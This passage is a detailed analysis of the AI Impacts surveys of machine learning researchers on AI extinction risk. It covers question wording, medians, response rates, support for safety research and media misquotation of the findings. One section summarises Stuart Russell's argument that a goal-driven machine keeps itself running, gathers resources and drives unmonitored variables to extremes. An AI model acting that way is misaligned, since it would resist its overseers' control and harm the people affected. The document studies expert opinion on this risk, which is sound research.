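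AI Impacts also warns against reading "median 5%" as "about 5 percent of researchers expect extremely bad outcomes". Forty-eight percent of respondents gave such outcomes a probability of at least 10 percent, so about a dozen more answers of 10 percent would have raised the median from 5 to 10 percent.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

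Many established researchers were also concerned. In the same wave, 58 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, as did 56 percent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 percent of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

### Two questions about extinction

The label "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" leaves unclear how bad an impact must be to qualify. One respondent might include a permanent dictatorship, while another might count only extinction. Grace added the two extinction questions to resolve this ambiguity. Both ask for the probability that a stated cause will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

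| | General extinction question | Loss-of-control question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cause | "future AI advances" | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" |
| Answers in 2022 | 149 | 162 |
| Median in 2022 | 5% | 10% |
| Answers in 2023 | 1,321 | 661 |
| Median in 2023 | 5% | 10% |

In 2022 the median probability for the general question was half that for the loss-of-control question, although a consistent person should give the general question at least as high a probability. If people fail to control a future AI system and it destroys humanity, then future AI advances have destroyed humanity. The general question also covers disasters in which AI does exactly what its users want, such as a terrorist group using it to design a virus or a government using obedient machines to keep power forever.

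### Why the narrower event got the higher figure

When she published the first results, Grace suggested this might be because different people answered the two questions and the median was near the divide between 5 and 10 percent. AI Impacts later named chance and the representativeness heuristic as possible causes.

Chance could easily explain the 2022 result. With about 150 people in each group, the share giving any particular answer or higher could differ between groups by up to 11 percentage points without indicating a real difference.

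A small difference in answers could look like a doubling because of where the median falls. Respondents favour round numbers, so few answers lie between 5 and 10 percent. If 47 of 100 people answer 10 percent or more and the rest answer 5 percent or less, the median is at most 5 percent. If just four of the rest had answered 10 percent or more instead, the median would be at least 10 percent.

In 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent on the general question, and 51 percent did on the loss-of-control question. The pattern recurred in much larger groups, so chance is a less convincing explanation than it was in 2022. But the four-point difference is still slightly smaller than the margin of error for groups of this size, which is just under five points. Reliably detecting a true difference of four points would require about 2,500 answers to each question.

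The representativeness heuristic could explain the direction of the difference. People who rely on it judge how likely something is by how well it matches a picture in their mind, so a specific story can seem more likely than a vague description that includes it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about a woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Similarly, losing control of AI is a familiar story, whereas respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to think of a story themselves.

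A third version of the question, new in 2023, repeated the general question but added "within the next 100 years". The deadline makes the event narrower, as naming a cause does, but without adding a story. Of the 655 people asked, 41 percent gave at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent for the version without a deadline. That difference is in the logical direction and larger than the margin of error, so respondents did pay attention to the wording. Naming a cause may have raised the answers while naming a deadline lowered them, as the heuristic would predict, but the evidence that naming a cause had any effect is weak.

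The median can jump easily, as it did in the fourth wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the median for the general question had risen to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2 percent, so the median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18. It reports 1,489 answers, which Portfolio gives as the total for all three versions of the question.

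The difference between 5 and 10 percent in 2022 is therefore not evidence that researchers thought loss of control twice as likely as extinction from AI in general. Anyone who quotes the 10 percent should also give the 5 percent from the broader question. A future survey could include both questions for some respondents, to test whether they still rate the narrower event as more likely.

### Extinction or something else

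Since the extinction questions also had medians of 5 and 10 percent, AI Impacts guessed that much of what respondents had called "extremely bad" was on the scale of human extinction. Grace and colleagues later wrote that the similar answers might suggest this. The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. People often answer 5 percent for anything that seems unlikely but possible, so questions about quite different events could easily have the same median.

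The means are harder to reconcile. In 2023 the mean was 9 percent for an extremely bad impact and 16.2 percent for the general extinction question, even though extinction and permanent disempowerment should be only part of what counts as extremely bad. The assumption about HLMI does not easily explain this, since it should, if anything, make disaster seem more likely.

The question format may be responsible. Respondents had to divide their probability among five results on the outcome question, but entered a single number on the extinction question. The order may also matter. The extinction question came near the end, after respondents had read either an argument about AI risk or a definition of safety research that mentions "existential risks", and either could have brought dangers to mind.

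A better way to learn what respondents meant by "extremely bad" is to compare each person's answers to the outcome and extinction questions. Most of the 311 people who answered an extinction question in 2022 should also have answered the outcome question. If many of them gave 10 percent to an extremely bad impact but only 1 percent to extinction or disempowerment, they had milder disasters in mind.

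Even the extinction questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that she included disempowerment because she was interested in any scenario that effectively ends humanity, including ones with survivors. One respondent might answer 5 percent because they see a 1 percent chance that everyone dies and a 4 percent chance that machines permanently take all important decisions away from people. Another might give the same answer but mean extinction only, and there is no way to distinguish the two from the survey data.

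Grace sees some evidence that literal extinction is a small part of the total. Some respondents commented on other outcomes, and in her experience AI researchers more often express concern about issues other than extinction. She warns that "risk of extinction" can therefore be a misleading summary, especially if "extinction" makes readers think of different causes than "disempowerment" would.

Answers to another question from 2023 fit her impression. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 79 percent for the manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh of the eleven for extreme concern. But a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it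 would be terrible, and the question does not separate the two, so a low rank is compatible with a 5 percent chance of disaster.

The safest way to describe the result is to quote the question's own phrase, or to write "extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" if space is short. A team repeating the survey could ask everyone who gives a probability above zero to divide it between extinction and disempowerment. The team would then have to define disempowerment, since respondents may give very different probabilities for a gradual loss of influence and a violent takeover.

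### Whether 5 percent means 5 percent

Few people have much practice estimating the probability of rare events. Someone who writes "5 percent" might mean only "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and might just as readily give "one in a million" as an answer.

A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues gives some support to this worry. Grace and colleagues report that, in that study, college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, or almost a factor of a million, depending on how the question was asked. For the much lower estimates, the participants had first seen examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had then answered in the form "1 in X". If the same effect applied in full to the AI researchers, an answer of 5 percent could become about one in 20 million.

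In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the effect matters much here. The first is that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She accepts that many answers of 0 and 1 may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

This is a good reply to the claim that respondents rounded a tiny number up, and the outcome question supports it too, since a quarter of the 2022 respondents were willing to answer 0. But it doesn't address the deeper worry that respondents had no particular number in mind. A person with only a vague sense that something is unlikely may answer 5 percent on a scale from 0 to 100 and one in a million on a scale that starts with the odds of lightning strikes, and neither answer would be a rounded version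 of what they believe.

Grace also points out that many people answered 10 or 50 percent. If people who answered 5 percent meant something below 1 percent, it is unclear what those who gave the higher answers meant. It would be odd if they meant their numbers literally while hardly anyone held a view close to 5 percent. This makes it unlikely that all the answers are a million times too high, though the answers of 5 percent could still be distorted to a smaller degree.

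She adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that the lower estimates are not necessarily better. The second point is fair, because the lightning example may have lowered the answers, just as a percentage scale may raise them. Her last argument is that people who think about AI risk for longer should come across other small probabilities and lower their estimates, but the respondents who had thought most about it gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This is weaker evidence, because people who are already worried have more reason to keep thinking about the risk.

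Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less sensitive to such examples than the participants in that experiment because of their technical knowledge and training with numbers, though nobody has tested this in the survey.

Forecasts from other groups give some idea of how much the answers depend on who is asked. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The AI experts' figure is fairly close to the survey's 5 percent, given that they were asked only about extinction, not disempowerment, and only up to 2100. The superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities, and their figure was much lower, but it was still thousands of times higher than one in 20 million.

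Questions that don't require a number avoid the problem of scale. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, 36 percent agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" is vague, and such a war might not end humanity. Still, the result suggests that the concern does not come from using a percentage scale.

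The survey therefore supports the claim that a typical researcher did not dismiss the risk, but not a precise estimate of 5 percent. It cannot reliably distinguish belief in a 2 percent chance from belief in an 8 percent chance. A later team could measure the effect of the scale by having a random half of the respondents answer in the form "1 in X", preferably without the lightning example, so that only the answer format differs.

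### More support for safety research

Respondents said how much society should prioritize safety research compared with how much it does now, rather than giving a probability. Their answers changed more clearly than any of the estimates of risk.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

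The share of respondents choosing "more" or "much more" safety research rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022. The samples were small, with 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the margin of error on the change is only about 9 points. The whole increase was in "much more", while "more" stayed at 35 percent. Support for less research hardly changed, so the increase came mainly from a drop in the share who favored the current level.

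The table's 2016 figures come from the 2022 results page from AI Impacts and differ slightly from those in the original study. There, Grace and colleagues list 41 percent for "about the same" and 12 percent for "much more", and in their text they give the share wanting more priority as 48 percent. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

The definition of safety research is broad, covering any AI research whose main aim is to reduce the potential risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. The examples include research on long-term existential risks, making algorithms easier to understand, formally verifying software and studying policies that would spread the benefits of AI. A researcher who wants more reliable medical software and thinks extinction is absurd could sincerely answer "much more". The 69 percent therefore shows wide support for work on the risks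 of AI in general, but it is not the share of respondents worried about extinction.

In 2023, 70 percent of respondents wanted safety research to be prioritized more, so the increase lasted. The mean probability of an extremely bad impact fell back to its 2016 level in the same survey. Support for safety research evidently does not depend on expecting such an impact.

### Russell's problem: important, but not especially urgent

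Respondents who did not get the question about safety research read an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He assumes that a highly capable machine will choose the actions that best serve its assigned goal. That goal may not match human values, which are hard to write down. Whatever the goal, the machine has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it succeed.

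Russell then argues that if a system can adjust n variables but its goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values when doing so helps with those k. As he puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system that controls a city's traffic might be able to change travel time, noise, fuel use and the danger to pedestrians, so n is 4. If its only goal is to shorten travel time, k is 1, and it may let cars race past schools even though nothing has malfunctioned.

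Respondents said how important this problem is, how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is. The table combines neighbouring answers.

| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem, or not an important one | 30% | 18% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| Important (2016) or very important (2022) | 34% | 37% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 63% | 40% |
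| As valuable | 28% | 33% |
| More valuable | 8% | 27% |
| Easier than other AI problems | 26% | 14% |
| As hard | 42% | 29% |
| Harder | 33% | 57% |

The possible change to the wording of the second-highest answer about importance does not affect the main trend. The share of respondents who rejected the problem or called it unimportant fell by 12 points, and the share who placed it among the most important in the field quadrupled. If the second-highest answer did become "very important", some people might have chosen it over the top answer, which would have made the increase at the top smaller.

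In 2022, 58 percent of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but only 27 percent thought it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems. Both answers can be sincere. Someone who expects HLMI in forty years may think researchers will understand the problem better once more capable systems exist. Others may have judged it too hard to make progress on, since most respondents rated it harder than other problems. A person can also call many problems very important but can't rate all of them as more valuable to work on than the rest.

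The low figure for current value is compatible with the support for safety research, which covers much more than this one problem. Respondents judged safety research against the attention it currently gets, but Russell's problem against other problems in AI. A researcher might want twice as much work on a neglected problem and still think other problems deserve more. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, although the share placing Russell's problem among the most important in the field fell from 21 to 13 percent.

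### The intelligence explosion argument

Opinion on the intelligence explosion argument changed much less. The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The table shows how likely respondents thought the argument was to be broadly correct.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
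| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

AI Impacts reports that 54 percent of the 2022 respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being correct, up from 51 percent in 2016. That figure is accurate but could give the impression that most researchers believed the argument, when only 33 percent called it likely or quite likely, up from 29 percent, and 46 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely. There were also fewer of the most confident supporters than in 2016, so the answers show no clear move towards belief.

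The argument is also conditional, so a respondent can agree that machines doing nearly all research would cause rapid acceleration and still doubt that machines will ever do that much research. It would therefore be wrong to say that "a third of researchers expect an intelligence explosion". When asked directly how likely a dramatic acceleration was within two years of HLMI, respondents gave a median probability of 20 percent in both 2016 and 2022, and the middle half of the 2016 answers ranged from 5 to 50 percent.

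Readers who take these figures from the journal paper could misread them, because a chart in its appendix pairs "quite likely" with 0–20 percent and "quite unlikely" with 81–100 percent, the reverse of the answer options in the questionnaire.

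## Quoting the finding that about half gave at least a 10 percent chance

In the spring of 2023, speakers, newspapers and podcasts repeated a claim from the 2022 survey that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The claim is based on two results, from different questions that received different numbers of answers.

AI Impacts reports that 48 percent of respondents to the outcome question gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" impact of HLMI, and 25 percent gave it no chance. Since 559 people answered, about 268 gave 10 percent or more, 140 gave zero, and 151 gave something in between. Quoting only the 48 percent hides how divided the respondents were.

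The other result comes from the loss-of-control question, which 162 people answered. Mathias Sundin, who writes for the news site Warp News, criticised the popular claim in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023). He reports that 81 of the 162, exactly half, gave at least a 10 percent chance.

That count may be slightly too low. The median answer was 10 percent, and with 162 answers the median is halfway between the 81st and 82nd. If 81 people had answered below 10, the median could be exactly 10 only if nobody had answered 10, which is unlikely for such a popular number. The true share was probably a little over half. "About half" is accurate either way, and the public data would show the exact count.

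For the general extinction question, AI Impacts gives only the median, which was 5 percent among 149 people, so fewer than half of them must have given 10 percent or more.

The usual margin of error for a share p among n answers is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This comes to about 4 points for the outcome question and 8 points for the loss-of-control question. If the respondents were a random sample of researchers, the true shares would probably lie between 44 and 52 percent and between 42 and 58 percent, respectively. But the formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between people who answered and people who did not, or for a question that many people misread.

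### How people worded the claim

According to Sundin, the claim had been circulating since late 2022 and gained momentum when Tristan Harris made it the main argument of a popular talk. Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, before GPT-4 was released in March 2023. They told their audience that the figure had surprised them.

Harris and Raskin then repeated the claim in the New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in the second paragraph of *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark used it twice in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), a Time magazine essay arguing that people were ignoring the danger.

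Other versions use the outcome question instead. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Video Link* transcribes an NBC interview in which Lester Holt described the survey before questioning Raskin. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, introduces a collection of quotations with the 48 percent figure.

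| Source | Whose opinion | Event | Question it best matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin | "50% of AI researchers" | Humans go extinct because they cannot control AI | Loss-of-control question, 162 answers |
| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems | General extinction question by its wording, loss-of-control question by its figure |
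| Tegmark | "half of AI researchers" | AI causes human extinction | None |
| *Video Link* | "nearly half" in a survey of AI researchers | An extremely bad outcome like human extinction | Outcome question, 559 answers |
| If Anyone Builds It | 48 percent of respondents in a survey of "738 attendees" | "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Outcome question, 559 answers |

Harris and Raskin name the right cause but leave out disempowerment. They also present the answers of 162 people as the opinion of a whole field.

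Harari and colleagues keep the reference to disempowerment, in brackets, and write "half of those surveyed", which is more careful. But their readers would still wrongly conclude that over 700 people answered the question. The quotation also omits the words about inability to control AI, so it describes the general extinction question, on which fewer than half gave 10 percent or more. Harari and colleagues call the respondents researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts chose them because they had published at NeurIPS or ICML, regardless of where they worked.

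The 2022 survey had no question about extinction alone, so none of its figures can support Tegmark's sentence. When he repeats the claim, he widens it to "half of all AI researchers".

Holt's version is the most accurate of the five. He says "nearly half", attributes the answers to survey respondents and treats extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The website's version is also close, but it gives the number of people who responded to any part of the survey and calls them attendees, though they were authors who may not have attended. Neither version mentions that respondents had to assume HLMI would exist.

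### The comparison with boarding an aeroplane

Harris and Raskin followed the figure with a comparison, and Harari and colleagues opened their essay with the same one. Both asked whether you would board an aeroplane if half of the engineers who built it told you it had a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. Almost anyone would refuse, so the comparison turns a survey result into an argument for slowing down.

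Sundin objects to the aeroplane comparison because nobody in 2023 knew how to build an AI much smarter than people. He says asking researchers about its risks was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. He is right that the two 10 percent figures rest on different evidence. An aircraft engineer can draw on inspections, test flights and crash records, while the survey respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist.

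This makes the estimate less reliable, but it doesn't reduce the risk. The Wright brothers could not have judged the safety of a jumbo jet, but a passenger who learns that nobody can predict how a plane will fly has no more reason to board it. The objection also weakens as companies get closer to building such systems.

More seriously, the comparison leaves out the benefits. A passenger who stays at home loses a trip, whereas respondents to the outcome question on average gave a 24 percent chance to an extremely good impact and 14 percent to an extremely bad one. An experimental operation that might cure a serious illness or kill the patient would be a closer match. The comparison also omits the views of the other half of the engineers, and in the survey a quarter of all respondents saw no risk of an extremely bad impact.

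Tegmark compares AI to an incoming asteroid that half of astronomers think has at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. This comparison has the same faults to a greater degree, because an asteroid offers no benefits and astronomers can calculate its orbit.

### Why 4 percent is not the response rate

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim in a 2023 blog post and was not convinced by the survey. Sundin, who recommends her post, bases his own argument mainly on the response rate. He gets 4 percent by dividing the 162 people who answered the loss-of-control question by the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted.

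A response rate is the share of people asked who answered, and most of the 4,271 would not have been asked this question even if they had taken the survey. If a shop invites 1,000 customers to a survey, 200 take part, and each gets one of four questions at random, then each question gets about 50 answers. That is about 5 percent of the customers invited, but the response rate is still 20 percent, because the other 150 participants were not asked that question.

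The 2022 survey worked in a similar way, and at most 180 people could have seen the loss-of-control question. Sundin calculates that 22 percent of the 738 respondents answered it and calls that low too, but this figure also mostly reflects how many people the software selected to see the question.

A fair response rate should account for the people who left early, because the extinction questions came near the end. The 536 people who finished the survey were 12.5 percent of those invited, and nearly all of them would have answered whichever questions they got. So the response rate for the loss-of-control question was about 12 or 13 percent. For the outcome question, which went to everyone, it was 559 out of 4,271, or 13 percent. Both rates are lower than the 17 percent usually quoted for the survey, but more than three times Sundin's figure.

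In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that had more respondents than any of her surveys up to 2023 but a response rate of only 4 percent.

Grace also replies to the claim that only a handful of people answered the questions about extinction. In 2023, 97 percent of respondents answered one of the two types of question that mention extinction, and 95 percent answered the other. Her reply is weaker for 2022, when 559 of the 738 respondents answered the outcome question and only 311 answered an extinction question. She concedes that her team may have caused some of the confusion by describing the methods too briefly, and calls the 2022 blog post "terse".

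Having only 162 answers makes the result less precise, but it doesn't make it biased, because the software chose at random.

Several of Sundin's other objections are correct. People who spread the claim chose the extinction question with the higher median and did not mention the other one. Harari and colleagues got the number of people wrong. The sample came from two machine learning conferences, so "AI researchers" is too broad a label. Because the sample was drawn at random, it is a reasonable sample of authors at those conferences, apart from non-response.

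Sundin also points out that the popular claim omits the hopeful answers. He counts 110 people who gave an extremely good impact at least a 50 percent chance, and 50 who gave an extremely bad impact at least that chance. But he overstates this when he writes in his summary that twice as many respondents "believed in a good outcome than a bad one". His counts cover only people who gave one of the two extremes at least that chance, and they were less than a third of those who answered. Among everyone who answered, the mean probability was 50 percent for good outcomes and 31 percent for bad ones.

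### What the people who did not answer leave open

Even with the right response rate, 87 percent of the 4,271 people invited did not answer the outcome question, so we don't know how many of the full group would have given an extremely bad impact at least a 10 percent chance.

Without any assumption about the 3,712 people who did not answer, the data allow a very wide range. If none of them would have given 10 percent or more, only the 268 who did would count:

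268 / 4,271 = 6 percent

If all of them would have, the share would be

(268 + 3,712) / 4,271 = 93 percent

The 87-point gap between the two figures is the share of people who did not answer, so inviting more people narrows it only if a larger proportion respond. In 2023, 2,704 of 18,459 people answered the outcome question, and the same calculation gives a range of 6 to 91 percent.

For the loss-of-control question, a response rate of 12 or 13 percent gives a range about as wide as for the outcome question, with some added uncertainty from the smaller sample. Starting from 81 out of 4,271 would be wrong because it would again count people who never got the question as having refused it.

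The table shows what share of everyone invited would have given at least a 10 percent chance, under different assumptions about the people who did not answer. The most extreme assumptions are possible but not plausible.

| Share of non-respondents who would give at least 10 percent | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 24% | 27% |
| 38% | 39% |
| 48% | 48% |
| 100% | 93% |

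If fewer than 10 percent of everyone invited held this view, then fewer than about 4 percent of the non-respondents held it, compared with 48 percent of the respondents. A gap that large would be extraordinary for a survey whose invitation did not mention risk. The 2023 evidence also makes it unlikely. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, and people educated in Asia, who tended to estimate higher risks, were less likely to respond.

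But a smaller difference is quite possible. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give 10 percent or more, the overall share would be 27 percent, and "about half of AI researchers" would be badly wrong. The true share seems most likely to be between a third and a half, though this is a judgement. Narrowing the range much further would require answers from the people who ignored the survey, which nobody has collected.

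### The 2023 result and the criticism that continued

When the team repeated the questions in 2023, the share giving an extremely bad impact at least a 10 percent chance fell to 38 percent. The share was higher on the three extinction questions, so Grace and colleagues report a range of 38 to 51 percent.

| Question | At least 10 percent in 2022 | At least 10 percent in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, extremely bad impact | 48% of 559 | 38% of 2,704 |
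| General extinction question | Fewer than half of 149 | 47% of 1,321 |
| General extinction question, within 100 years | Not asked | 41% of 655 |
| Loss-of-control question | About half of 162 | 51% of 661 |

In one place, the journal paper gives the figures for the extinction questions as the share of people who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. That must be a slip for "at least 10 percent", the wording in the abstract, because the median for the loss-of-control question was 10 percent, and it would have been higher if 51 percent of people had answered above 10. The difference matters because so many people answered exactly 10.

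The fall from 48 to 38 percent on the outcome question is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is less than 5 points. The high drop-out in 2022 could explain the whole fall only if more than nine in ten of the 179 people whose answers are missing would have answered below 10 percent. Whatever the cause, a writer who says in the present tense that half of AI researchers hold this view should at least mention the 38 percent from the larger survey.

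Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey, which had a larger sample. Most of them apply equally to the 2022 survey. The title presents the exaggeration as a fact, but the critics in the article object mainly to the questions, and none has evidence of what non-respondents believe.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. He thought almost any answer to the latter questions could support an alarming conclusion.

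The assumption about HLMI limits what the outcome question can show, but it cannot be the main source of the high figures. The extinction questions don't include it, and in 2023 they produced higher shares than the outcome question. Respondents could also give an answer that didn't sound alarming, since they were free to write 0, and many did. But Dietterich refused to respond because of his opinions, and Grace cannot tell how many others did the same.

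Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey's question about human extinction did not specify how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. His complaint doesn't change how many people gave at least 10 percent, but it makes their answers harder to interpret. Two people who both wrote 10 percent may have imagined quite different disasters, so a reader cannot combine their answers as evidence for either one.

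Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the team had not included the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. Researchers there might well answer differently, but no wave up to 2023 shows whether they would. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Less-cited authors did reply more often in 2023, but their answers were much like those of senior researchers.

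Other critics pointed to money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its priorities. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that funding for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to the respondents. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to bring that bias back to please a funder. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the results were rigged. People who already care about extinction may still be more likely to think of asking about it, but anyone can read the questions and judge them.

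Dietterich's more basic complaint is that most respondents are not doing a careful risk analysis, and the survey does not require them to defend their numbers. Grace largely accepts this and says the forecasts are rough and should prompt more dedicated analysis, but she says they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. The non-respondents hardly matter for that purpose, because 268 researchers gave an extremely bad impact at least a 10 percent chance.

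### Two sentences that fit the data

A correct quotation should identify the question, give the number of people who answered it and describe the event in full. These two sentences do so for 2022:

> In a 2022 survey of authors at two machine learning conferences, 559 people answered a question about the long-run impact on humanity if machines could ever do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Of these, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that the impact would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 25 percent gave this no chance.

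In the same survey, 162 people from a random subset of respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half of them put it at 10 percent or more. Another 149 people estimated the chance of the same outcome from future AI advances in general, and their median answer was 5 percent.
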